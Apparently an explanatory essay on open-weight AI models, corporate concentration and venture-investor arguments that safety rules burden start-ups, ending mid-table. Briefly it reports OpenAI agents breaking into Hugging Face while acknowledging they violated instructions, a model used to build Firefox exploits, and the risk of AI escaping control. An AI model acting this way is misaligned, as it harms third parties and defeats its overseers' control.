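Some progressives think open-weight models could loosen the largest companies' hold on AI much sooner than separating cloud companies from model developers would, because separation would take a new law and a developer can publish a model's weights at any time. Others expect little change, because the same companies would still supply the chips, the cloud computing and the software around the model. The two groups often have different companies in mind. An open-weight model competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to closed models, but it may bring more business to Nvidia and Amazon.

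### Freedom to leave a supplier

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, presents a detailed case for openness in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, updated in September). Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal.

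Krikorian also gives an example of the danger of relying on a supplier. According to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article on the first edition of Mozilla's report, the American government issued an export order on 12 June 2026 that made Anthropic stop serving its Claude Fable 5 model to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Businesses that relied on the model lost it without notice, which would not have happened with a model that ran on their own computers.

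Open models are also cheaper, and the best are not far behind closed models in ability. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and cost 60 percent as much. It scored two points below Fable 5 and cost 30 percent as much. Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 almost tied with OpenAI's Sol on automated tasks but did worse than Fable 5 at fixing real software problems. Closed models kept their lead in professional knowledge work and very long texts.

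Mozilla's index figures date from 1 September, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, and Mozilla admits that the gap "resets every release cycle". The research group Epoch AI provides a steadier measure. On its index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That delay probably matters little to a business that uses AI for routine work such as sorting invoices.

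Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, made the competition case for open weights to start-up founders in July 2024. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, she argued that open weights let a small company spend its money on a product instead of on training a model, and leave it less exposed if a closed developer suddenly raises its prices. FTC staff argued that month that open weights could also improve consumer choice and reduce costs, and that models running on people's own devices could be more private and easier to audit. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, quotes the staff's argument in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*.

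People with nothing to sell also supported openness. New America's *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics* describes a letter in which dozens of groups and scholars asked Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, to protect open models. They feared that closed AI would repeat the history of the internet, where a few large companies came to dominate a network that had been fairly open.

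### What a download leaves out

Much of this argument's appeal comes from open-source software, but most open-weight models are not open source. The Truthout essay *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* explains the difference. To meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, a developer must publish the parameters and all the code for training and running the model, and must describe the training data in detail. It must also let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. A typical open-weight release includes the parameters and enough files to run the model.

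Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the definition requires. Licences can also be restrictive. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral attached a revenue carve-out to the licence for one of its models. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, which is much more than most companies release.

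The missing data make it harder to hold a developer to account. With the weights alone, a researcher can test whether a hiring model rejects more women than men, but may never learn which data caused the difference. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of model downloads, found that open-weight models overtook truly open-source ones for the first time in 2025, while developers disclosed less about their data.

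Khan spoke of "open-weights models" instead of "open-source models" for this reason. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object even to sorting AI into open and closed, because different parties control its many components, from computing power to labour.

### The companies around the model

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, thinks the industry has exploited people's confusion of open-source AI with open-source software. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published in February 2026, she called open-source AI "narrative arbitrage", meaning that people assume it spreads power because open-source software arguably did. A programmer can do a lot with free software and an ordinary computer, but Whittaker argues that large AI models still require huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and that a few companies also control distribution and set the technical standards.

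She thinks open models are useful because people can adapt them, inspect their training data where the developer has released it, and run them on site to keep confidential information there. Signal uses a small open-source model to find faces in photographs so that people can blur them. But she argues that these uses don't reduce the concentration of power, and that claiming they do distracts people from measures that might.

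A year earlier, her former colleagues at the AI Now Institute had examined the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, and Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 percent in a day. In *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of its 2025 report, the institute points out that shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose the same day. When models become cheap, a company with data centres or hundreds of millions of users can offer AI at a lower cost. Cheaper AI may also lead people to use so much more of it that total demand for computing grows. The institute cites Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who expected this.

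Judging by one day of share prices, investors guessed that a cheap model would hurt one of the largest companies and help three others. That is only a guess, but it suggests that "the largest companies" may be too crude a category for this debate.

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) adds that AI start-ups can't reach customers without the largest firms' infrastructure. It cites OpenAI's offer to buy Google's Chrome browser as evidence. If a company as famous as OpenAI wanted to buy a browser to reach more people, a small firm with a free model would presumably struggle to reach them.

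Openness can also help a company attract outside developers, who build tools for its model, find faults in it and adapt it to new uses, often without pay. Their improvements make the model more attractive, and having learned to work with it gives them a reason to stay. Khan warned founders about firms with "open-first, closed-later" strategies, which use openness to draw developers in and then restrict access once they depend on it. The FTC accused Meta of doing this to developers who built apps that worked with Facebook. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the same pattern is occurring on a larger scale, with technology giants benefiting from an open internet and then building a closed layer on top of it.

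A company cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so the trap works less well here than it did on Facebook. But the company can keep its next model closed, and old models lose value quickly.

In *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration saw a risk that open weights would create "the perception of more competition". The market could seem to have more players while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

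### A council changes its model

Suppose a county council pays OpenAI for a model that summarises social workers' case notes. It decides to download an open-weight model with a free licence instead. It can run the model in a rented cloud or on its own servers.

| | Paid service | Downloaded model, rented cloud | Downloaded model, own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee to the model's developer | For every use | None | None |
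| Cost of computing | Included in the fee | Rent to a cloud company | Chips, electricity and upkeep |
| Who can cut off the service | Developer or its cloud supplier | Cloud company | The council |
| Where the case notes go | Developer's systems | Cloud company's systems | Nowhere |
| Who fixes faults | Developer | Council or a contractor | Council or a contractor |
| Who trains the next version | Developer | Developer | Developer |

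OpenAI loses a customer whether the council runs a downloaded model in Microsoft's cloud or on its own servers. If the council uses Microsoft's cloud, it pays Microsoft rent, but Microsoft loses its share of the fee the council used to pay OpenAI. According to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. If the council buys its own servers, it doesn't have to pay a cloud company, but it will probably buy chips that Nvidia designed.

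The council may not save money either. @IT reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73 percent when it hosted open ones itself, but Stripe handled 50 million requests a day. A council with a few thousand case notes a month would leave an expensive server idle most of the time. Several councils could share one, though somebody would have to maintain it.

Maintenance is a common obstacle. In a survey for Mozilla of more than 950 developers, 79 percent used open models. Only 51 percent of those users had put an open model into regular use in a finished product, while 63 percent of closed-model users had done so with a closed one. Mozilla blames missing tools and support more than the models themselves.

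The software around a model controls what the model can see and do, and Mozilla thinks this software may matter more than the model. If the council's staff use the new model through Microsoft's office software, the council still relies on Microsoft even though it has replaced OpenAI.

The change removes some dependencies. OpenAI can no longer raise the price, and an export order against OpenAI would not stop the council's work. The council also keeps families' records off anyone else's computers by using its own servers. But the social workers and families have no more say than before over whether a machine should summarise their cases. A progressive who cares most about privacy could count the change as a success, while one who cares about workers' control might see hardly any improvement.

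### Two letters in July 2026

The dispute became more public in the summer of 2026, when Chinese open-weight models were catching up and the US government was considering a ban on them. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz, which had long defended open models on behalf of start-ups. Truthout reported that the list had passed 270 names by 3 August. Google, OpenAI and Amazon appear in the later list on Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

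The signatories wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, in which a developer uses one model's outputs to help train another, though they accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argued that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few closed models would make each one a single point of failure for society.

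In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison read the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting open models over safety concerns. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter while arguing against a ban. Mozilla later wrote that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

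Signing the letter doesn't commit a company to releasing a model, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep their best models closed. Nvidia and the cloud companies can profit whichever model a customer runs. These interests don't make the letter's arguments wrong, and nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation signed too. The list of signatories is hard to reconcile with the libertarian version, in which established companies use safety rules to suppress open competitors, because most of the largest companies were publicly asking the government not to restrict open models. A progressive might call that request an attempt at corrosive capture.

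On 28 July employees of frontier developers published a very different letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with support from two AI-policy nonprofits. It drew more than 1,300 signatures. The employees warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that development could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to slow development.

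A Truthout essay criticises both letters. It predicts that customisable models will spread through the economy while a few corporations keep the most powerful systems and help write the rules for them. According to the essay, this requires no conspiracy because both letters take private ownership and continued AI development for granted, without addressing whether the public may refuse the technology.

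The essay is more persuasive about the first letter, whose signatories openly ask for public money and wider adoption. Its criticism of the second letter is a prediction about who would manage a slowdown. Companies could end up defining the dangers, as the essay warns, but a government could also appoint independent inspectors and give the companies no vote.

The letters also conflict more than Truthout acknowledges. If frontier developers slowed down while others kept training and publishing models, open models, which are about four months behind, could soon catch up. An international agreement would therefore have to cover developers who publish their weights, and they might well see it as one of the "premature restrictions" the first letter opposes.

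### Weights that nobody can recall

Progressives who welcome competition can still object to releasing open-weight models because the release cannot be undone. Khan told the founders that criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. The developer of an open-weight model cannot close an abuser's account, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. Truthout also worries that the developer, the vendor and the institution that uses the model can all blame one another for harm.

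Recent research on hacking gives this worry more substance. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a study of attacks on the Firefox browser built with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. The researchers used the model to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim needed to click only once. Mozilla, one of the main advocates of open models, makes Firefox, so it has a direct interest in how people misuse these models.

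The signatories of the July letter reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. A small software company can use an open model to look for flaws without asking anyone's permission, whereas Anthropic chose who could join Project Glasswing. But an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to write a fix and get it to millions of users.

Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, somewhat longer than their general lag. Defenders with access to the best closed models could use those months to repair software, so delaying open release might do some good even though the capability would eventually spread. The Sanders and Casar bill would require developers to get authorisation before distributing an advanced model, which would presumably cover publishing its weights.

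### Dependence on Chinese developers

Openness may weaken American companies without spreading power very widely. Tech.eu reports that Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8. Infobae reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten models that process the most text are open-weight, and seven of those are Chinese. By March 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times from Hugging Face, about twice as often as Meta's Llama models.

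The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis that found at least a dozen Chinese institutions producing state-of-the-art models. A field with that many developers sounds fairly competitive, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* suggests that the popularity of DeepSeek and Qwen could signal a new consolidation of market power.

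A council that runs a Chinese model on its own server need not send anything to China. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted Chinese companies' hosted services, and businesses there have continued to run the downloaded weights themselves. But the council would depend on a Chinese developer to publish the next version, and it could not fully check how the developer had trained the current one. Whittaker sees the United States and China as the industry's two centres of power, and thinks other countries embrace openness partly because they worry about depending on either.

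A ban would not necessarily help a progressive who shares this concern, because it would remove many of the cheapest alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers might have to go back to those two companies.

### Facts and goals

Some of these disagreements are factual and better data could settle them, such as how much money open models take from the largest companies. MIT Sloan reports a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, in which closed models accounted for close to 80 percent of usage and nearly 96 percent of revenue. Users therefore paid roughly a sixth as much per unit of text for open models. Mozilla regrets that so little revenue goes to the people who build open models, but the lower prices also saved customers money.

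Open models' share of usage on OpenRouter has since passed half. But OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of spending on running AI models, and it attracts people who like to switch between models. Its figures don't show which companies own the data centres that run the models. To test Whittaker's argument, a researcher would have to follow customers who switched to an open model and check whether their total spending with Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell. Another factual question is how much open weights help attackers compared with defenders.

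Progressives also disagree about goals, and even perfect data would not settle those disagreements. Khan wanted start-ups to have a fair chance against established companies, and Mozilla wants people to be "owners, not renters". Whittaker wants democratic oversight of the technology that institutions depend on, and Truthout wants the public to be able to limit AI or refuse it. If a hundred start-ups used a free model to build software for monitoring warehouse workers, the market would be more competitive, but the workers would be no better off.

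Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) makes a proposal that many people on both sides could accept. It would make computing power, data and models openly accessible, hold those who run them accountable to the public, and require each project to serve a defined public purpose. The Swiss consortium, with its public supercomputers, comes fairly close to this model. The proposal would not satisfy someone who thinks a public body should use less AI, whoever owns it.

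Openness can even conflict with local control. The Māori broadcaster that Krikorian admires works under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The Open Source Initiative, however, wants anyone to be able to use an AI system for any purpose. A community with good reason to fear how outsiders would use its language may prefer to decide who can use the model.

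## Why do venture investors and libertarians say that safety rules crush start-ups?

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) joined Microsoft and Nvidia in signing the July 2026 letter defending open-weight models. Its partners distrust large technology companies, mainly because they expect those companies to use the law against newcomers. The partners argue that a safety rule can ruin a start-up even if nobody intended it to, because compliance costs small companies far more in proportion to their size.

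### Why the same rule costs a small company more

Some compliance costs are roughly the same for every company. Suppose a law requires each AI developer to write a safety plan, pay an outside laboratory to test its models and employ someone to deal with the regulator, at a total cost of $3 million a year. A company with $3 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance. A start-up with $6 million would spend half, and would have to raise its prices by 50 percent to cover the cost.

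*The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI and adds that established firms have more regulatory expertise as well as more money. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, gave it as testimony to a House subcommittee. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast that big companies wanted a barrier where "you need to have fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to be in the AI business (Fortune, 2023).

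Delay also hurts a small company more than a large one. If a start-up has $18 million in the bank and spends $1 million a month, a six-month wait for official approval uses up a third of its cash. An established company can keep selling its existing products while it waits.

Legal uncertainty may stop a start-up from raising money. A large company can survive if one of its dozens of products turns out to be unlawful, but a start-up often has only one product, and an investor who can't estimate the risk can fund something else. The venture investor Bill Gurley cites the American telecommunications law of 1996 as an example. According to the newsletter The 19th Hole, he says that telecoms equipment makers got 15 percent of venture money when the law passed and less than 1 percent within a few years. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s may explain much of that fall.

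The reasoning about fixed costs is sound, but it doesn't apply equally to every company or every rule. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller attacks a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller objects that a ten-person start-up could not cope with such rules. But hardly any ten-person start-up trains a frontier model, and one that had raised enough money to do so could probably afford the tests too.

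Miller has a better argument about open-weight models. If the rules stopped developers from releasing these models, start-ups that had never trained a model would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. A threshold that exempted the start-ups from the rules would not spare them this expense.

### Baptists and bootleggers

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known statement of the investors' case. Andreessen borrows a comparison from economists who study Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was destroying society, and bootleggers made a fortune because it removed their legal competitors. In his AI version, the Baptists are people who really fear extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that created "a cartel of government-blessed AI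 vendors".

Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. That makes his theory harder to refute than the motive claim. Geoffrey Hinton's sincerity doesn't count against it because, in his theory, the cartel relies on sincere people to hide its self-interest.

Andreessen's main example is Dodd-Frank, the 2010 banking reform. Lawmakers presented it as a solution to the problem of banks that were "too big to fail", and he points out that the same banks are now much larger. Some of them had also grown by taking over failing rivals in 2008, before Congress passed the law.

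He also suggests that some of the apparent Baptists are bootleggers because universities, think tanks and campaign groups pay them to attack AI. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of the essay, observes that Andreessen never applies this test to himself, though he gets richer as AI succeeds. His firm, a16z, has since extended the charge in *The Precautionary Empire*, which argues that advocacy groups often "entrench the incumbents already in power". That description doesn't fit the AI Now Institute well, since it wants governments to make those incumbents sell their cloud businesses.

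Andreessen accepts that attacking motives isn't enough, so he also argues that the danger is imaginary. He writes that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no goals, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will. This argument is much weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions. But investors can drop it and still make the argument about cartels.

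Gurley made a similar case in September 2023 at a technology conference in Los Angeles. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the audience shouted on his cue, "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Gurley's firm, Benchmark, had invested in Tropos Networks, whose equipment would have let cities offer free Wi-Fi downtown. Verizon and Comcast lobbied for bills in Pennsylvania to protect themselves from this competition, and similar rules spread to other states. This is a fair example of capture, but it involved direct protection from a competitor rather than a safety rule that happened to cost small firms more.

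Gurley also accused leading AI companies of spreading a negative message about open-source models because those models were their biggest threat. Mollman quotes some support for this from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said that year that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping models closed. Sutskever expected safety to matter more later. His remark is good evidence that competition influenced OpenAI's own releases, but he wasn't discussing what the law should require of anyone else.

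Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches founders, agrees that established firms use regulation to hold back newcomers. But Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, thinks Gurley gave start-ups bad advice by praising Silicon Valley's distance from Washington. Uber, Airbnb, Tesla and SpaceX all broke into regulated markets, and Blank says they built "impenetrable moats" by doing so. Gurley himself sat on Uber's board. Blank advises founders to plan their lobbying from the first day. But all four companies are survivors that raised enormous sums, which is roughly what the fixed-cost argument would predict.

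By 2026 Gurley had a second explanation for Anthropic's conduct, which he calls his "Dr. Frankenstein theory". Benzinga's *Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Isn't Building Software, It's Midwifing a Deity* reports that he spent about 30 days with the company's public materials and concluded that some of its leaders are "excited about building a species that's superior to humans". If the theory is right, these leaders believe what they say about AI's power, so a wish to shut out competitors can't fully explain why they say it.

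Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the complaint into a political cause in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They argue that start-ups that become dominant then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by obtaining laws that newcomers cannot satisfy. They say start-ups lose these fights because big companies have a stronger presence in Washington. Andreessen and Horowitz therefore promised to support any politician who backed start-ups, regardless of party. They treat high prices in health care, education and housing as sure signs of regulatory capture, and they connect capture with slow productivity growth across the economy. High prices and slow growth have many other possible causes, and Andreessen and Horowitz do not try to separate them.

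### Punishing the user and leaving the developer alone

Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than how companies develop it. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, he says, the law punishes the attacker, and no special law dictates how companies make hammers. Similarly, the technical protocols behind websites and email carried no regulatory obligations, but anyone who used them to break the law was still liable. He thinks most harmful uses of AI are already illegal under laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices.

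Governments regulate how companies make many products that are more dangerous than hammers, including medicines, cars and explosives. The hammer analogy works only for someone who already thinks AI is more like a hammer than a medicine. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), which reports the investor David Sacks's version of the regulatory capture argument, notes that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

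Under Perault's principle, the law would forbid sharing intimate images without consent, whatever tool produced them. A court could punish a man who used an image model to make a sexual picture of a colleague and sent it round the office, but a prosecutor would first have to prove that he shared it. A company that sold an app specifically for making such pictures might also be liable. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model would have no duty to test it or filter its training data, and a start-up that trained an image model for designing kitchens would not have to do anything to comply.

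This is a real advantage for that start-up, but for the colleague much depends on whether anyone catches the man. Perault accepts that catching him takes money and skill. As a law student, he spent a summer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, where he saw how hard it is to build a case. He wants governments to give prosecutors technical training and help agencies share information.

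But if the sender is anonymous or lives abroad, there may be nobody to prosecute, and a conviction doesn't remove the picture from other people's phones. A developer could prevent thousands of such pictures by blocking the requests, but a pure use-based rule would not require it to.

Enforcing existing law also works only if the use is already illegal. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that wasn't. At the time, no federal criminal statute specifically targeted people who shared AI-made sexual images of adults without their consent, and Congress passed one only in 2025. Andreessen also wrote that governments should ban any new bad use that appeared, which is roughly what Congress did, but until then victims had to rely on a patchwork of state laws.

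A use-based rule helps least when nobody misuses the AI. For example, when OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face, no customer had asked them to. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued for negligence afterwards, but a rule limited to harmful uses would not have required OpenAI to secure its tests beforehand.

Nathan Labenz pressed Perault on this point in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a 2025 interview on his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. The firm had recently bought the podcast's network. Labenz said that punishment comes too late for some harms. If a laboratory leak had started a pandemic that killed more than ten million people, a fine would hardly be an adequate response, and a sufficiently powerful AI might escape control before its developer released it. Perault replied that society had not restricted biological research after COVID-19, because the research that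 creates risks also helps fight viruses.

Perault said that he did not know the law on biological research, and that law doesn't really support his argument. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, and staff who handle the pathogens must pass security checks. These rules govern research and apply whether or not anything has leaked.

Perault had a stronger reply, which was that he doubted the safety plans many bills require developers to write and publish would prevent many accidents. Labenz largely agreed that such a plan is a weak barrier, but he wanted to avoid "flying blind" about what companies were building. Perault would instead give consumers a short sheet of "AI model facts", such as the date when a model's training data ends. That date would help someone who asks a chatbot about last night's basketball game, but the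 government would not learn from the sheet what an unreleased model can do.

They also disagreed about laws that cover only five or ten companies. Supporters of these bills see this narrow scope as a concession to investors. Perault called it "the thing we fear most", because it means accepting that only a handful of companies will ever build the most capable models. He wants a founder with ten engineers to be able to try. Labenz thought the cost of computing power already limited the number of companies. Perault agreed that such barriers exist but saw no reason for the government to add another.

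In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, his colleagues at a16z also object that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. They would therefore wait to regulate development until researchers understand AI's marginal risks, the danger it adds to what people could already do with older tools. Waiting makes sense if early mistakes are small enough to correct, but people who worry about catastrophe deny that they will be.

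### Free-market analysts object to more than the cost

An investor in start-ups could in principle accept a strict rule that exempted start-ups. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Perault said revenue thresholds were clearly the way to identify companies that could afford to comply. An exemption solves only part of the problem for libertarians, who also object to officials deciding what a large company like Google may build.

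Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, developed this view in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. This principle doesn't protect start-ups from competition, so it gives the state no reason to intervene if the largest company invents the best product and drives its smaller rivals out of business.

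Chilson makes a similar argument but focuses more on competition. He thinks AI markets are highly competitive at every level and that overregulation is the main threat to them. He accuses President Biden of trying to draw the biggest companies into a "soft standard-setting cabal" that would have disadvantaged smaller ones. He also criticises Lina Khan's warnings about market power but approvingly cites her support for open-weight models.

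Chilson's figures do not fit his warning well. He says that 11 developers around the world produced models as good as GPT-4 in 2024, and that AI start-ups raised $131.5 billion in venture capital that year. Biden's executive order on AI, which Chilson thinks put the country on a path towards less competition, was in force throughout the year. Chilson could reply that the order imposed few binding duties, or that there would have been even more start-ups without it. But the figures show no harm from regulation, and they suggest that investors were not very frightened.

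Some libertarians also support some AI regulation. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a federal transparency standard. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* called for scepticism "whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation". It quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who thought that 50 separate state laws would be burdensome and could make models harder to understand, but that national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go".

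On that point Mittelsteadt, the Cato analyst, largely agreed with the executive whom the article accuses of trying to keep out competitors. They disagreed mainly over whether states should act while Congress did nothing. Perault, the investors' representative, was more hostile to transparency rules than Mittelsteadt was, and said many of the proposed ones probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

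### What they want from government

| Who | Government should | Government should not |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Work with companies to use AI for defence against crime, disease and cyberattacks | Regulate open-source AI, protect large companies or assist start-ups |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024 | Loosen rules in health care, education and housing; admit more skilled immigrants; promote American technology companies abroad | Block large companies from buying start-ups, or tax unrealised capital gains |
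| Perault, 2025 | Enforce existing laws on harmful conduct, with better-trained staff | Regulate how companies develop models |
| Gurley, 2023 | Make political donations public the moment they arrive | Regulate AI prematurely |
| Chilson, 2025 | Remove old regulatory barriers and support open-weight models | Create new barriers |
| Mittelsteadt, 2025 | Adopt a national transparency law | Leave transparency to 50 states |

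In 2023 Andreessen wanted the government to give start-ups no help. A year later he and Ben Horowitz wanted "a whole-of-government program" to help American technology companies succeed around the world, and in 2025 Perault spoke of giving start-ups better access to computing power and training data. A strict libertarian would object to much of this. The antimonopoly scholars Narechania and Sitaraman also want the government to make computing power more widely available.

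a16z now wants legislation too. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm says Congress "can and should" design a federal framework that protects both competition and people from harm. This separates it further from analysts who, like Dickinson, would rather rely on the common law.

The investors disagree most sharply with the antimonopoly school about acquisitions. A venture fund often makes its money when a larger company buys one of its start-ups, so Andreessen and Horowitz object when regulators block these purchases, even though they also warn that incumbents are out to strangle start-ups. Founders may well benefit from such a sale, but a law that put competition first would sometimes block it, and the agenda does not account for that.

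### What the investors stand to gain

Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that the firm's policy follows from the economics of its funds, which last ten years. If AI products boomed and then caused so much harm that the market collapsed a year later, the firm would not get the returns it wants. This gives it a reason to care about safety, but only about harms that would damage the market within the life of a fund. It has less reason to pay for protection against an unlikely disaster that would mostly harm other people.

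*The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) criticises Andreessen Horowitz's political programme and tallies the firm's donations. When Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, he said that "the future of our business" was at stake, along with new technology and America (*Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, Fortune, 2024).

All of this gives investors a reason to exaggerate the costs of safety rules and ignore the public benefits, but it does not make the arithmetic of fixed costs wrong. A fairer test is whether the firm sides with start-ups when their interests differ from those of large companies.

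The record is mixed. In November 2024 the firm issued a joint statement with Microsoft, the largest investor in OpenAI. Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024) says that "responsible market-based approaches" are the best way to encourage innovation while ensuring safety. Start-ups and Microsoft can both benefit from light regulation, so the alliance is not sinister. But both the alliance and the July 2026 letter are hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies are using regulation to crush small ones.

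Perault's view of SB 813, however, suggests that he wanted more than just less liability for AI companies. The California bill offered the industry less liability by letting companies use a safety certificate as a defence against lawsuits. Perault saw promise in it, but he feared that only large companies would be able to afford the certificate, which would leave small ones to face the lawsuits.

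The "Little" in Little Tech refers to the start-ups, not their investors. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money, much of it from pension funds, university endowments and other large institutions. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* describes Andreessen's firm as having "massive fund sizes". The firm's Little Tech agenda sets no upper limit on how rich a start-up can be, and it includes SpaceX and Tesla among the successes that show why start-ups matter.

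This weakens the fixed-cost argument as it applies to the companies most likely to train advanced models. A start-up with ten employees and $200 million from investors can afford a lawyer. A founder with no outside money has a stronger complaint, but she is probably building an application on another company's model, so a law on frontier development might not apply to her. The law would still hurt her if it raised the price of that model or forced it off the market.

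Some investors own part of the companies they accuse. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir who runs the venture firm 8VC, said in September 2026 that he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic, but he called what Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing "very dangerous" and said he did not want an "oligopoly" controlling AI policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that he was objecting to efforts by people close to both companies to fund outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He said that "safety is a real thing" but urged caution about fear and regulation.

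Lonsdale's stake in Anthropic makes his criticism more credible, because his shares would probably be worth more if the rules shut out Anthropic's competitors. But 8VC also invests in many younger technology companies that such rules could hurt, and Open Magazine doesn't give the size of either stake.

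## Do AI safety laws burden small companies more than large ones?

The argument about fixed costs depends on a law applying to every company, but California, New York and Illinois have exempted small ones. Their safety laws put nearly all the work on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under these laws. This answers the simplest version of the investors' complaint, but the laws can still affect small companies through their suppliers and customers. The European Union's rules for the most capable models also have no revenue threshold.

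### What the laws require

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used the cost of training to decide who was covered, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws. Its successor, SB 53, uses computing power and revenue instead, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois then adopted the same thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the three enacted laws a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

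| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
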